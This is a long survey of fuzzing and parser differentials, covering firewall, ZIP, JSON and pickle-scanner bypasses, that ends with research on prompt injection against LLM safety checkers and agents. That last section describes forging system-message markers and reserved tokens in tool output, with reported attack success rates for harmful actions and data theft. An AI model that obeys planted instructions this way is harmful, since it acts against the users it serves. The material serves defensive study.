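Code coverage is a useful guide, but tests that run all of the code can still miss bugs. Kirschner and Soremekun give the example of a function that divides by zero when its second number is 0. One set of four inputs runs 100% of the code without triggering this error.

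Feedback can also stop guiding the fuzzer. Crump and colleagues describe a function that checks ten characters separately, counts the correct ones and returns true only if all ten are right. A fuzzer gets credit for the first input that passes each check, but no extra credit for an input that passes nine at once. Rewarding a higher count makes the problem easy, but someone has to know that the count matters.

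**Rule probabilities** also give control over generation. *Inputs from Hell* (Soremekun, Pavese and colleagues) parses sample inputs to learn how often each alternative in the grammar occurs. Generating with those probabilities yields inputs like the samples, and inverting them yields unusual ones. In the divisor example, most sample numbers had several digits, so inversion produced mainly single-digit numbers. One of the resulting calls, `euclid(1,0)`, triggers the division by zero.

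Kirschner and Soremekun's FDLOOP adjusts the probabilities toward a goal the tester chooses. It generates inputs, flips some of their characters, runs them all and selects the one that best meets the goal. It then relearns the probabilities from that input, alters them slightly and repeats the process. If the goal is to trigger exceptions (errors that interrupt a program), a single call to `euclid(21,0)` that triggers one is enough to make zeros more common in the next round.

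The researchers tested FDLOOP on 20 Java programs that read JSON, CSS or JavaScript, with four goals: code coverage, complex inputs, exceptions and long running times. It beat all five rival methods in 86% of settings and was up to twice as effective as the best of them at causing exceptions. But goals can conflict. In the divisor example, the inputs FDLOOP chose to maximise exceptions all crashed the function and covered only 18% of its code.

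Ordinary rule probabilities have a more basic weakness because they treat each choice as independent of the others. Suppose half of a set of real verdicts are `safe[]` and half are `unsafe` with one code. A probabilistic grammar fitted to these verdicts assigns a probability of one half to each label and one half to an empty list. It then chooses the label and the list independently, so half of the records it generates are contradictory, such as `safe[B]` or `unsafe[]`.

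*ExplainFuzz* (Baiget, Maene and colleagues, 2026) uses a probabilistic circuit, a network of sums and products that represents a probability distribution. It builds a separate node for each grammar symbol at each possible start and end position, up to a maximum input length, so the probability of an expansion can vary with its place in the input. A tester can also require, for example, that every database query contain `GROUP BY`, and sample only queries that meet this condition.

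The comparison was with Grammarinator, which mutates existing inputs using a grammar:

| Method | Bugs triggered, SQL | Bugs triggered, XML |
|---|---|---|
| Grammarinator | 35.3% | 10% |
| ExplainFuzz, learned distribution only | 39.7% | 82.5% |
| ExplainFuzz with conditions | 63% | 100% |

Learning the distribution accounted for most of the improvement for XML, but it added less than five percentage points for SQL, where most of the gain came from the conditions. The conditions are still useful, but they depend on a tester who has some idea of where to look.

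### What a grammar leaves out

Length fields are one of several features of real formats that context-free grammars can't express. A grammar for tables of comma-separated values can't require every row to have the same number of fields. Other common examples are matching XML tags, the rule that a program must declare variables before using them, and checksums.

This is a bigger problem for generators than for parsers. Suppose the verdict record allowed lists of any length and also had to state the number of codes, as in `unsafe 2[A,C]`. A generator expands the count and the list separately, so a random digit would be correct about a tenth of the time. A random 32-bit checksum would be correct about once in 4.3 billion attempts.

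When one field depends on the rest of the input, a generator can produce the rest first and then calculate the field. When rules affect one another, the generator has to search for an input that satisfies them all. ISLa, an early constraint-based generator, lets a tester add logical conditions to a grammar and passes them to a general-purpose solver, which is very slow with strings. Its successor, FANDANGO, starts with random strings from the grammar, scores each by how close it comes to meeting the conditions, and improves the best ones by mutation and crossover. This made it about a thousand times faster than ISLa on common grammars.

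FANDANGO also tends to find the simplest solution to its constraints. When Crump and colleagues required equal numbers of fields per row, it produced only tables with a single row or a single column. When they asked for three rows and three columns, it took more than ten seconds per table.

FANDANGO-RS translates the grammar into data types in the programming language Rust, so the compiler can optimise the code for that particular grammar. This made most operations 1,000 to 10,000 times faster. The tool also compares candidates on each condition separately instead of adding their scores together. It ranks one candidate above another only if the first is at least as good on every condition and better on at least one.

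The team tested both changes by generating programs in a subset of the language C, with rules such as "declare variables before use". A standard compiler, gcc, decided which programs were valid. These are the average results for one minute of generating and compiling:

| Requirements | FANDANGO | FANDANGO-RS, one total score | FANDANGO-RS, separate scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar only | 1,493 valid of 3,100 | 656 of 5,600 | (same as total score) |
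| Grammar and validity rules | 540 of 540 | 2,145 of 2,145 | 2,142 of 2,143 |
| Grammar, validity rules and at least five statements | None produced | 0 of 584 | 877 of 939 |

The last row matters most because the programs in the row above it are nearly all trivial. Making a program longer usually breaks one of the validity rules, so a search with a single total score gets stuck, however fast it runs. With separate scores, a long program with a few mistakes can survive until a later step repairs it.

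The method can't distinguish a set of conditions that is difficult to meet from one that is impossible. It also relies on rewarding partial progress, and a checksum allows almost none, so calculating the checksum directly is still better. The 877 programs are not very realistic, since many contain statements such as `!true;` that do nothing.

Some tests also need several inputs in the right order. *FuzzySQL* (2026), a paper on database testing, notes that many grammar-based fuzzers still struggle with dependencies between statements and with the state that earlier statements leave behind.

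### Having a language model write the generator

Somebody has to write the grammar and its conditions, which can take a lot of work. Csmith, for example, which generates C programs, has about 80,000 lines of code. Language models could help, because they were trained on many file formats and programming languages.

Asking a model to generate every test input is too slow. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Low-Cost and Comprehensive Non-textual Input Fuzzing with LLM-Synthesized Input Generators* that generating a million images at ten seconds each would take 115 days. General-purpose models also can't directly produce most of the binary files that programs read, and 73% of the programs in the FuzzBench benchmark accept only binary files.

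Their tool, G2FUZZ, prompts the model to write Python scripts that create such files. AFL++ then alters the files at high speed, and G2FUZZ uses the model again only when coverage stops growing. The researchers ran it on 34 formats, including images, video and PDF. Fuzzing one program for a day with GPT-3.5, an old and cheap model, cost less than $0.20 in model fees. The tool found 10 bugs in current software.

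ELFuzz (Chen, Dolan-Gavitt and Lin, 2025) focuses more on improving the generator itself. It starts with a script that produces random text, and a model repeatedly rewrites parts of it or joins pieces of two versions. ELFuzz evaluates each version by which lines of the target program it reaches, not just how many. A script that reaches 6 lines can be worth keeping alongside one that reaches 11 if the other script misses some of those 6. On its best benchmark, ELFuzz achieved more than five times the coverage of the next-best method. In 14 days it found five previously unknown bugs in cvc5, a program that solves logical formulas, and three of them were exploitable.

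*Typed Template Fuzzing* (Maltsis and Winterer, 2026) describes Typos, the newest of these systems, which uses the model only to label each expression in existing programs with its type and the variables available at that point. Typos then replaces expressions with others of the same type, without a grammar, a parser or further calls to the model.

The model has to reproduce each program with annotations and makes copying errors, so Typos keeps only the annotated expressions from the model's version and takes the rest from the original. Without this repair step, the share of usable templates fell by 73% on average. Running the model on 54,720 programs cost about $215.

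Over six months, Maltsis and Winterer ran Typos on 27 programs that together read 21 languages. They reported 135 bugs, 128 of them new. On average, the programs accepted 96% of the inputs, close to the rate for generators that specialists write by hand for one language.

G2FUZZ, ELFuzz and Typos all use ordinary code to produce the tests. This is fast and takes little compute, and a tester can read the generator and correct it. The main risk is that the model leaves a feature of the format out of the generator, since running the generator will not reveal the omission.

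### How does a fuzzer recognise a failure?

A crash is the easiest failure to detect because it looks the same in every program. Google's OSS-Fuzz service checks for crashes, programs that hang or run out of memory, and alarms from sanitizers, which are extra checks that stop a program when it misuses memory. It can do this without anyone specifying what each program should do. Abarajithan and colleagues report that the service has helped find and fix over 13,000 vulnerabilities and 50,000 other bugs in 1,000 open-source projects.

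A program can also give a wrong answer and keep running. In Kirschner and Soremekun's divisor function, `euclid(0,4149)` returns 1, although the greatest common divisor of 0 and 4149 is 4149. That input belongs to the set that covered all the code with no exceptions. The function is meant for positive numbers, so zero is arguably out of bounds, but so is the zero that crashes it. A crash oracle catches the crash but misses the wrong answer. It would also miss Triton AI's script silently allowing content because the model had put a 1 in quotation marks.

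**A broken property** can expose such errors. A property is a statement that should hold for every input, or every pair of related inputs. Typos, for example, revealed a formula that the solver Z3 wrongly declared satisfiable. Z3 supplied values for the variables, but they didn't satisfy the formula. Anyone can check an answer like that by substituting the values into the formula, without knowing how to solve it.

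Checking properties can't catch a failure that nobody thought to write a property for. Abarajithan and colleagues stress this for hardware, where faulty behaviour rarely crashes a simulation. Six of the 52 hardware fuzzers they reviewed measured only how much of a design was reached and had no rule for deciding whether the design behaved correctly.

**A disagreement between programs** can reveal a failure without anyone specifying the right answer, as long as the programs should give the same one. In a 2026 revision of their paper, Crump and colleagues ran FANDANGO-RS for one minute to compare gcc with a C compiler written by Claude Opus 4.6. The new compiler accepted programs that declared the same variable twice in the same scope or initialised global variables with non-constant values, both of which gcc correctly rejected.

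The team found these differences because it deliberately included programs that broke a few of the rules. A generator that produces only valid input can't show that a parser accepts invalid input. For example, a parser that wrongly accepts `unsafe[A,D]` would also accept all 26 verdict records. Typos is designed to count an input as valid if the program under test accepts it, so it can't detect this fault either.

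Comparison misses a bug when both programs make the same mistake. It also raises false alarms where a standard allows more than one behaviour, which is why Csmith is designed to generate only C programs with a single correct meaning. A disagreement doesn't by itself show which program is wrong, but that hardly matters for some security problems, where the disagreement itself is the danger. PICKLEFUZZER and ZipDiff, for example, look for files that different parsers read differently.

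Suppose a program should block every `unsafe` verdict record that lists code C. One tester watches for crashes, another checks that reordering the codes never changes the decision, and a third compares the program's decisions with those of another program written to the same specification.

| Bug | Crash | Reordering the codes | Comparison with a second program |
|---|---|---|---|
| The program crashes on an empty list | Found | Missed, since an empty list has only one order | Found, if the second program doesn't crash |
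| It reads only the first code, so it allows `unsafe[A,C]` | Missed | Found, because it blocks `unsafe[C,A]` | Found, if the second program reads both codes |
| Its author misread the specification, and it ignores C altogether | Missed | Missed | Missed, if the second author misread it too |

A tester could catch the last bug by checking that every `unsafe` record containing a C leads to a block. Such a rule is simple to write for a three-letter code but much harder to write for an LLM checker's judgement of a kettle review, where the verdict must be correct and a wrong one doesn't cause a crash.

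Even a good oracle only flags possible bugs. Someone still has to reproduce each failure, reduce the input to the part that triggers it, and work out which reports share a cause. Developers confirmed 107 of the 128 new bugs from Typos and had fixed 74 by the time of the paper. They had confirmed none of the 13 reports about gccgo, a Go compiler.

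## What goes wrong when two parsers read the same input differently?

Many security tools check an input and then pass it, unchanged, to another program that uses it. The check only works if both programs interpret the input the same way. When two programs interpret the same input differently, the mismatch is called a parser differential. The dangerous kind occurs when the tool approves one interpretation and the program behind it acts on another.

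More exactly, let *C*(*w*) be the checker's reading of an input *w*, and let *D*(*w*) be the reading of the consumer, the program that uses the input. A policy *P* decides which readings are acceptable. The check fails when

*P*(*C*(*w*)) = allow, but *P*(*D*(*w*)) = block.

Many differences between readings are harmless by this definition because the policy gives the same answer for both. The checker may also hit an error and produce no reading. If it fails open, the consumer still receives the input.

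If an LLM checker's template code cuts long reviews short, the checker can fail this way by approving a review that ends in abuse. But the research on parser differentials mostly concerns ordinary software, where the checkers are certificate authorities, web firewalls and file scanners.

### Why do parsers disagree?

The best-known early work is *PKI Layer Cake* (Kaminsky, Sassaman and Patterson, 2009), which covers the certificates that identify websites. It describes other problems besides the zero-valued characters described earlier. Each name in a certificate has a numeric label showing what kind of name it is. Some parsers stored this label in too small a space, so a very large number could wrap around and become the label for a website's name. Parsers also differed in which name they used when a certificate contained several.

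Ali and Smith, in *A Survey of Parser Differential Anti-Patterns* (2023), found examples going back to at least 2000. They analysed 18 cases and sorted them by root cause:

| Root cause | Example | How the readings differed |
|---|---|---|
| Programming error | Android apps | The verifier misread a length as negative, so it checked different bytes from the ones Android extracted |
| Disagreement about where a field ends | Internet Explorer | The browser displayed one site's name and fetched a page from another |
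| Error in one format that spreads to another | Zoom chat | A malformed character made one message look like two to the recipient's program |
| Different rules for tidying input | F5 network equipment | Two servers simplified the same web address to different paths |
| Same structure, different meaning | GitLab | The front server ignored a header that changed the type of request for the server behind it |
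| Duplicate names | Android apps | An archive held two files with the same name, and the verifier and the installer chose different ones |
| A human reader | PDF malware | A file's name looked like part of the PDF program's own security message |
| Unclear specification | Email addresses | Some parsers allowed an underscore in the host name and others didn't |

Researchers had usually described a parser differential as a valid input that two parsers both accept but turn into different parse trees. Several of these cases don't fit that description. The Zoom input contained a malformed character, so both parsers should have rejected it. In the GitLab case, the two servers could have built identical parse trees and still interpreted the request differently.

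A fuzzer that generates only valid input can't find the Zoom flaw, and an oracle that compares only parse trees can't find the GitLab one. Many programs never build a parse tree. Ali and Smith found one that parsed its input by searching it for a keyword with grep, a standard text-search tool.

The catalogue covers how differentials arise, but not which causes are most common, because Ali and Smith chose cases whose cause was clear from public information, limited the number in each category, and put some cases in more than one category.

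### Fuzzing archives, web requests and JSON

The bugs a differential fuzzer finds depend heavily on which parts of the programs' behaviour it compares. Kallus and Smith (2023) built one for Python programs that parse web addresses. Earlier coverage-guided tools had compared only exit codes, which programs return to report success or failure. An exit code can show that one parser rejected an address, but not that two parsers accepted it and found different site names in it. Kallus and Smith also compared the parsers' output, and found bugs in Python's standard library and in the most-downloaded package on PyPI, the public collection of Python software.

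ZIP archives are a harder target because office documents, Android apps and Java programs also use the format. *My ZIP isn't your ZIP* (You, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tests 50 ZIP parsers in 19 programming languages. Its fuzzer, *ZipDiff*, generates altered archives, gives each one to all 50 parsers and compares the files they extract. The paper sorts the disagreements into 14 types, 10 of them new.

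You et al. then built sample archives for each type and used them to compare all 1,225 possible pairs of parsers. Only four pairs agreed on all 14 types. A little disagreement on each type is enough to produce this result. Suppose that on each type, 40 parsers behaved one way and 10 another, with a different random 10 each time. A pair would agree on a single type about 67% of the time, but on all 14 only about 0.4% of the time, or about five of the 1,225 pairs.

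The researchers could get files past secure email gateways and tamper with signed Java packages without failing the signature check in Spring Boot, a popular web framework. Gmail and two other email providers paid them rewards. Go, LibreOffice and Spring Boot issued three CVEs, entries in the public catalogue of known security flaws. The researchers also proposed seven ways to reduce the ambiguity.

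**Web application firewalls** are closer in purpose to LLM safety checkers. They inspect each request to a website and block the ones that look like attacks. *WAFFLED* (Akhavani, Jabiyev and colleagues, 2025) tested firewalls from Amazon (AWS), Microsoft, Google and Cloudflare, along with the open-source ModSecurity. Its fuzzer used a grammar to generate requests in JSON, XML and multipart, a format for web forms and file uploads. Every request contained a simple attack that all five firewalls normally block. The fuzzer changed only the structure around the attack, so a request that got through did so because of how the firewall parsed it.

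The team counted a request as a bypass only if it got through the firewall and the web framework behind the firewall also parsed it and recovered the attack intact. Most firewalls let malformed requests pass because they can't parse them, and the team estimated that more than half of all altered requests could have counted as bypasses if getting through were enough. The team's criterion is very close to the definition above, since it requires both that the checker allows the input and that the consumer finds something the checker should have blocked.

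The team sent 373,670 requests and found 1,207 unique bypasses, after discarding any that included unnecessary alterations. JSON accounted for 557, multipart for 351 and XML for 299. The team counted bypasses for each combination of firewall and framework, so one weakness can appear several times, and sorted them into 24 classes. The paper's detailed results show no bypasses for AWS, so all 1,207 came from the other four firewalls, although the paper's summary attributes them to all five.

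Google classed the problem as high priority and paid a reward. Cloudflare said it was working on a fix, ModSecurity acknowledged the bypasses, and Microsoft was already replacing the affected rules. Akhavani and colleagues built a defence, HTTP-Normalizer, which uses a strict parser generated from the official grammar for multipart requests. It rejects a request or rewrites it in a standard form before it reaches the firewall. In a test on 63 known bypasses, it rejected 55 and rewrote the other 8, which Cloudflare's firewall then blocked. The tool handles only multipart requests so far, and the team tested it on bypasses they had already found, not on new ones designed to defeat it.

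Chains of web servers have a related problem called desynchronisation, or desync. When several messages travel over one connection, each server must work out where each one ends. If two servers disagree, part of one message can become the start of another. In *The Silent Danger in HTTP*, Mu, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue that earlier fuzzers did badly because they had no information about what was happening inside the servers, and that they concentrated on requests. Their tool, HDHunter, uses code coverage to guide its tests and looks for differences in how servers handle both requests and responses. It also covers responses from CGI programs, which are separate programs that a web server runs to produce a page. The team tested 19 HTTP implementations and found 17 new vulnerabilities in software including Apache, Tomcat and Squid. Nine of the vulnerabilities received CVEs, and the vendors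 acknowledged the reports and paid rewards.

Many LLM checkers write their verdicts in JSON. Parsers for it are hard to compare across languages because each language represents the parsed result differently. In *Cross-Language Differential Testing of JSON Parsers*, Möller, Weißberg and colleagues (2024) addressed this by converting the results to a common form based on consensus. Ali and Smith point out that the JSON specification recommends unique names within an object but doesn't require them, and doesn't define which value a parser should use if a name appears twice. One program may therefore take the first value and another the last.

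In *Cross-language fuzzing framework for JSON parsers* (2026), Kivalo and Ginzboorg compared 41 parsers from ten languages and two database engines, looking for cases where parsers gave different outputs for the same malformed or ambiguous JSON. They found exploitable discrepancies in 59.7% of the parser combinations they tested. They chose their starting inputs by hand from existing test suites and known trouble spots in the specification, so this figure doesn't predict how often two parsers will disagree about everyday JSON.

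Kivalo and Ginzboorg also audited about 20 open-source projects that used these parsers. They found three ways to bypass input validation and five flaws that let an attacker hang or crash a program, two of which had already been reported. One of the bypasses was in HAProxy, which distributes traffic among servers. In most cases, its JSON lookup functions returned different values than the servers behind it did. The researchers supplied a fix for one of the crashes and expected four new CVEs in all.

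### PickleFuzzer and the scanners for machine-learning models

Python programs often save data in a format called pickle. A pickle file is a small program, a list of instructions called opcodes that rebuild the saved object. Some opcodes import and call functions, so a malicious file can run any command on the computer that loads it. Python's documentation warns people never to load pickle files they don't trust.

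People still share machine-learning models this way. *PickleFuzzer* (Applegate and Kellas, 2026) cites an estimate that 80% of openly shared models used pickle in 2023. On Hugging Face, the popular model-sharing site, monthly downloads from repositories with pickle models rose from 500 million to 2.1 billion in the two years to March 2025.

Hugging Face runs several scanners that warn users about dangerous files. The public scanners known to Applegate and Kellas all use `pickletools`, a module that comes with Python and lists a file's opcodes without running them. Two other modules load the files, one written in Python and a faster one written in C, which Python tries first. In the notation above, `pickletools` supplies *C*(*w*) and a loader supplies *D*(*w*). The pickle format has no official specification, so it is whatever these three modules accept, and they don't all accept the same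 files.

The grammar therefore had to come from the code, so Applegate and Kellas studied all three modules and sorted the opcodes into four groups: those that take no argument, those that take an argument of fixed length, those that take a length followed by that many bytes, and those that take text ending at a marker such as a line break. PickleFuzzer strings together up to 20 random opcodes with valid arguments, then adds the opcode that ends the program. It also varies the settings that affect how a loader reads the file, such as the text encoding.

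PickleFuzzer replaces each import with one of three harmless stand-ins, because random opcodes may import random code, which could change the computer between tests. It computes the choice of stand-in from the imported name, so both loaders receive the same one. Leaving out the import opcodes would have left an important part of the format untested.

**The oracle** looks for two kinds of disagreement:

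- An *error discrepancy* occurs when at least one module reports an error and at least one other doesn't. PickleFuzzer ignores the type of error, because the modules often report the same problem in different ways.
- A *storage discrepancy* occurs when the two loaders finish with different contents in memory. PickleFuzzer converts the contents to text and removes memory addresses, which change from run to run, before comparing them.

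The first campaign ran for a week and produced over 42 million files that triggered error discrepancies and 1,500 that triggered storage discrepancies. After removing duplicates, the researchers had only 13 distinct problems, all of which the fuzzer had found in the first six minutes. A 12-hour campaign with much larger values found one more. Of the 14 problems, the C loader differed from the other two parsers in nine, `pickletools` in four and the Python loader in one.

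Four of the 14 were critical because `pickletools` stops with an error on a file that a loader will run. Applegate and Kellas demonstrated one of the four on Picklescan, a widely used scanner. Picklescan printed an error message and then reported zero infected files, although the file ran a system command that the scanner prohibits. They reported the four problems to a bug-bounty platform, which paid them $750.

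The parsers disagreed, but the file got through because the scanner failed open. A scanner that blocked everything it couldn't parse would have stopped all four kinds of file. It would also have raised some false alarms, since harmless files can contain the same unusual features.

If `pickletools` misread a file without reporting an error, failing closed wouldn't help, because the scanner would have no sign that anything was wrong. That would be worse for users than a reported error, and PickleFuzzer can't find this kind of problem. PickleFuzzer records only whether `pickletools` reported an error. It compares stored contents only between the two loaders, because `pickletools` doesn't run the opcodes and has no contents to compare.

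PickleFuzzer also generates only well-formed files, so it would miss flaws like Zoom's.

**A human auditor** provided the comparison. A researcher who hadn't seen the fuzzer's results spent about 60 hours examining the same three modules.

| | PickleFuzzer | Human audit |
|---|---|---|
| Discrepancies found | 14 | 14 |
| Found by this method only | 4 | 4 |
| Useful for evading scanners | 4 | 5 |

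The auditor found all four of the critical discrepancies that the fuzzer found, plus a fifth that the fuzzer missed, which involved a very large length. The fuzzer found four other discrepancies that the auditor missed, but none of them could defeat a scanner. The fuzzer was far quicker once it was running, but this comparison leaves out the time Applegate and Kellas spent studying the modules and writing the grammar. They can reuse that work on every new version of Python, whereas an auditor would have to start reading again.

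The overlap gives a rough idea of how many discrepancies remain. Ecologists estimate an animal population by catching two samples, multiplying their sizes, and dividing by the number of animals that appear in both. Here that gives 14 × 14 / 10, or about 20 discrepancies, of which the two methods found 18. The true number is probably higher, because the formula assumes that the methods are independent, and some discrepancies are easy for either method to find.

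Applegate and Kellas explain two of the fuzzer's misses by saying that the right combination of values had only about a 1 in 256 chance of occurring. That can't be the whole explanation, because a fuzzer that produced tens of millions of files should have hit that combination many times.

By the time the paper was published, Python's developers had fixed six of the 14 discrepancies the fuzzer found, including three of the four critical ones. They had left three others unfixed, and five reports were still open, including the fourth critical one. Without a specification, it often wasn't clear which module was wrong. Some fixes would also have needed extra checks that the developers didn't think were worthwhile.

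### What do the counts prove?

All of these studies found disagreements, often within minutes, in mature software that millions of people use. A developer who puts a checker in front of a consumer that has its own parser shouldn't assume that the two parsers agree.

The numbers can't be used to rank the formats, though, because each study counts something different. *WAFFLED* counts individual requests for each pair of programs, Mu and colleagues count vulnerabilities, and Applegate and Kellas count distinct differences in behaviour. Applegate and Kellas reported 14, but would have reported 42 million if they had counted files. The researchers also chose formats with a history of trouble, so the results don't show how often parsers disagree in general.

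The studies also don't measure how often attackers exploit these flaws. CVEs and rewards show that vendors took the reports seriously, but they don't show that anyone had exploited the flaws. There is some evidence of real attacks on model scanners. Applegate and Kellas cite malicious models found on Hugging Face that loaded normally but caused an error in the scanner. These few known cases aren't enough to estimate how often such attacks happen.

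The cause is less clear. LangSec's explanation is the complexity of the input language. Cisco reached a similar view after its own pickle fuzzer found similar problems in all three scanners it tested, which it attributed to the inherent difficulty of parsing pickle files safely. Applegate and Kellas put more weight on the missing specification. Both explanations could be right, since people writing a specification for a complicated format also have more cases to overlook.

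JSON does not fit the complexity explanation well. It belongs to a class of languages that LangSec's founders considered manageable, yet Kivalo and Ginzboorg found exploitable discrepancies in most combinations of parsers. JSON also produced the most bypasses in *WAFFLED*, though partly because more of the firewalls supported it. Without AWS, the averages are about 150 bypasses per firewall for XML, 139 for JSON and 88 for multipart. The gap between XML and JSON is small given how much more complicated XML is.

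Loose specifications explain the duplicate names in JSON better than they explain the multipart bypasses. The multipart format has an official grammar, and HTTP-Normalizer used it to reject or repair every bypass in its test. The bypasses arose because firewalls and frameworks accepted requests the grammar doesn't allow, each in its own way. For HTTP as a whole, PortSwigger's *HTTP/1.1 must die* blames the protocol. The security company argues that patching individual programs will never end desync attacks, because HTTP/1.1 turns minor bugs in finding message boundaries into severe vulnerabilities. It recommends moving to HTTP/2, and it has since built an AI system, described in *Can AI do novel security research?*, to look for more of these flaws.

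A better test of the competing explanations would run the same fuzzer on simple formats with loose specifications and on complicated formats with strict ones. None of these studies did that, but *WAFFLED* tested all five firewalls with the same kinds of altered JSON and multipart requests, under the same specifications, and found no bypasses in AWS's firewall. Complex formats and loose specifications can't explain why AWS's firewall differed from the others, so the difference must come from the firewalls themselves or their default settings.

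## Can a model keep the text it judges apart from its own instructions?

A structured safety checker resembles a website open to SQL injection because the model receives the policy and the review in one stream of tokens and processes every token in the same way. Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard, the two open guard models tested in *Unread or Unenforced?* (2026), also receive the text they judge inside their own prompt formats.

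The template code sets where the review starts and ends, but the model has to infer those boundaries from the tokens, so it can place them differently, just as two parsers can split the same input differently.

Reserved tokens are supposed to make this separation easy. Every token in the vocabulary has an ID, and the model represents each ID with a vector, a learned list of numbers. When the template code starts a message, it inserts the ID of a reserved token. A reviewer can type the characters displayed for that token, but the tokenizer can encode them as ordinary tokens, like any other text, so that only the template code can create a real boundary.

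However, Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026) found in *Same Bytes, Different Authority* that vLLM, a common program for serving models, turns marker text inside a user's message or a tool's output into the reserved ID. The logs contain the same characters whether or not this happens, so a developer can't tell from them which tokens the model received.

### Why doesn't web escaping protect a prompt?

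Web developers handle a similar problem by escaping. A browser treats an angle bracket as the start of a tag, so a website replaces each angle bracket in a visitor's comment with a short code, which the browser displays as a bracket but never treats as a tag. This works because the rules of HTML define what the code means, but no such rule governs how a language model treats an escaped marker. Many prompts also mark roles with characters that HTML escaping doesn't change.

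Rashidi (2026), in *Structural Role Injection in Handlebars-Templated LLM Prompts*, measured how HTML escaping affects the markers that separate roles in a prompt. Handlebars is a popular tool for filling in templates, and Microsoft's Semantic Kernel uses it as the default format for prompts. Handlebars escapes inserted text for HTML unless the developer turns this off. Rashidi passed six styles of role marker through it. Escaping altered every marker in three styles, four of the six markers in another, and none in the remaining two. Whether developers who follow the documentation are protected therefore depends on their prompt format, and they get no warning.

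Rashidi then ran 5,760 trials on four models, with an attacker controlling one field of the prompt. On GPT-4o mini, escaping cut the share of attacks that diverted the model from its task from 68% to 54%. The rate fell from 56% to 12% for one marker style that escaping breaks, but stayed at 100% for one that it leaves intact. GPT-3.5 Turbo followed 96% of injected instructions even without role markers, so escaping could do little to protect it, while Claude Haiku 4.5 followed none in any format. All four models are old, so these rates are weak evidence about current models, but which markers survive escaping doesn't depend on the model.

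The markers in these trials always reached the models as ordinary text. Rashidi expected escaping to matter more on servers that turn surviving markers into reserved tokens.

### Same text, different tokens

Zhan and colleagues measured how much difference the reserved tokens make. They used InjecAgent, a benchmark for AI agents (models that can use tools). The agent reads tool output containing a planted instruction, and the attack succeeds if the agent calls the tool the attacker named. The planted text imitated the start of a new system message. The researchers presented the same characters in two ways, encoding the forged markers as either reserved tokens or ordinary ones.

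Spelling out the markers made each prompt 7 to 33 tokens longer, which might affect a model by itself. The researchers therefore added a control that kept the reserved tokens but split ordinary words elsewhere in the tool's output until the token counts matched. Their measure is

Δ = success rate in the control − success rate with ordinary tokens.

| Model | Attacker's goal | Reserved tokens, length matched | Ordinary tokens | Δ (points) | No forged markers |
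|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Harmful action | 97.8% | 39.7% | 58.2 | 51.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Data theft | 99.2% | 49.1% | 50.2 | 53.4% |
| GLM-4.5 | Harmful action | 71.1% | 11.1% | 60.0 | 0.0% |
| GLM-4.5 | Data theft | 92.7% | 27.2% | 65.5 | 8.0% |
| Seed-OSS-36B | Harmful action | 84.8% | 26.2% | 58.6 | 31.1% |
| Seed-OSS-36B | Data theft | 78.6% | 39.3% | 39.3 | 57.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | Harmful action | 83.4% | 75.3% | 8.1 | 20.4% |
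| Qwen3-8B | Data theft | 90.0% | 89.5% | 0.5 | 41.6% |

The extra tokens alone changed the success rate by at most 1.7 points, so nearly all of the gap comes from the reserved tokens. On three of the four model families, encoding the forged markers as ordinary text cut the success rate by 39 to 66 points. On Llama-3.1 and Seed-OSS, the attack then did worse than one with no forged markers.

Qwen3-8B is the exception, probably because it writes out its reasoning before it acts. When the researchers turned the reasoning off, the gap for harmful actions grew from 8 points to 50. Attacks with reserved tokens worked about as well as before, but success with ordinary tokens fell from 75% to 36%. Apparently the reasoning had helped the attacker by leading the model to conclude from the look of the text that a new message had begun.

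Deng and colleagues had earlier run a similar comparison on Qwen3-8B and found no effect. The probability that the model would name the attacker's tool moved only from 100.00% to 99.99%. Using the same measure, Zhan and colleagues got nearly the same result on Qwen3-8B but a 40-point drop on Llama-3.1. On Qwen3-8B, the probability started too close to its maximum to register a change, even though splitting the markers the same way cut actual attacks by 54 points.

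To find the source of the effect, the researchers kept every token and replaced only the vector at each forged marker. With the vector of a different reserved token, the attack stayed at or near full strength on both models they tested. With the average of the vectors for the marker's ordinary pieces, it succeeded only 58% of the time on Llama-3.1. They also compared three models before and after instruction tuning, the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. All three favoured reserved markers only after tuning, which makes sense because reserved markers appear in that training only where a message really begins.

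The usual fix is an option in Hugging Face's tokenizer software that encodes reserved tokens in a text as ordinary ones, but it covers only tokens that the model's configuration declares "special". Zhan and colleagues found 67 distinct tokenizer configurations among the 400 most-downloaded chat models. In 33 of them, which cover 255 of the models, at least one marker that surrounds tool calls or tool output isn't declared special, so the option misses it. Forging only these undeclared markers still gave the attacker an advantage of 9 to 20 points on the four tested models that have them.

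A better fix is to encode untrusted text separately, with a copy of the tokenizer that can't produce reserved tokens. This stops the standard attack and changed none of 545 harmless tool outputs, but the model can still treat other text as a boundary. When the researchers searched for other spellings that survive the fix, the best ones brought the success rate for harmful actions back to within 2 to 12 points of the undefended rate.

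### A simple rule that models don't follow

If the tokenizer never turns untrusted text into a reserved token, a program could identify the author of any piece of text exactly by finding the most recent reserved start token and reading the role named right after it. The program only has to store one role at a time, so a finite-state machine can do this, which puts the task in the simplest class of the Chomsky hierarchy.

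Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs*, proved that a very small language model can follow this rule. Their hand-built network has two layers. The first layer checks what comes just before each token. The second gives the token at position *j* a score and concentrates on the highest-scoring one. Leaving out small approximation errors, the score is

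score(*j*) = *κj* + *β*(*r* + *s* + *ηf*)

Here *r* is 1 if the token names the user or a tool, *s* is 1 if a real start token comes just before it, and *f* is 1 if a look-alike does. Otherwise each is 0. A role name after a real start gets 2*β*, while the word "user" in the middle of a review gets only *β*. The first term favours later positions, but *β* is large enough that position only breaks ties.

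The result then depends on *η*, the weight given to look-alikes. If *η* is 0, the network identifies every role correctly, whatever text an attacker adds. If *η* is 1, a role name after a look-alike also gets 2*β*, and the network picks it over the real one if it comes later.

In a conversation without look-alikes, *f* is always 0 and *η* has no effect, so training on such conversations can't favour the correct rule over the faulty one. A third rule, which assigns roles based on the style of the text, also does well on normal data, because users tend to write short requests and tools tend to return structured data.

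| Rule for identifying the author | Normal conversation | Misleading style | Look-alike boundary | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go by style | Right | Wrong | Right | Wrong |
| Trust any start marker, real or look-alike | Right | Right | Wrong | Wrong |
| Trust only real start markers | Right | Right | Right | Right |

The entries for style hold with high probability under certain conditions, and the other entries hold for every conversation up to a set length. None of this shows which rule a real model will learn in training.

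### What do real models do?

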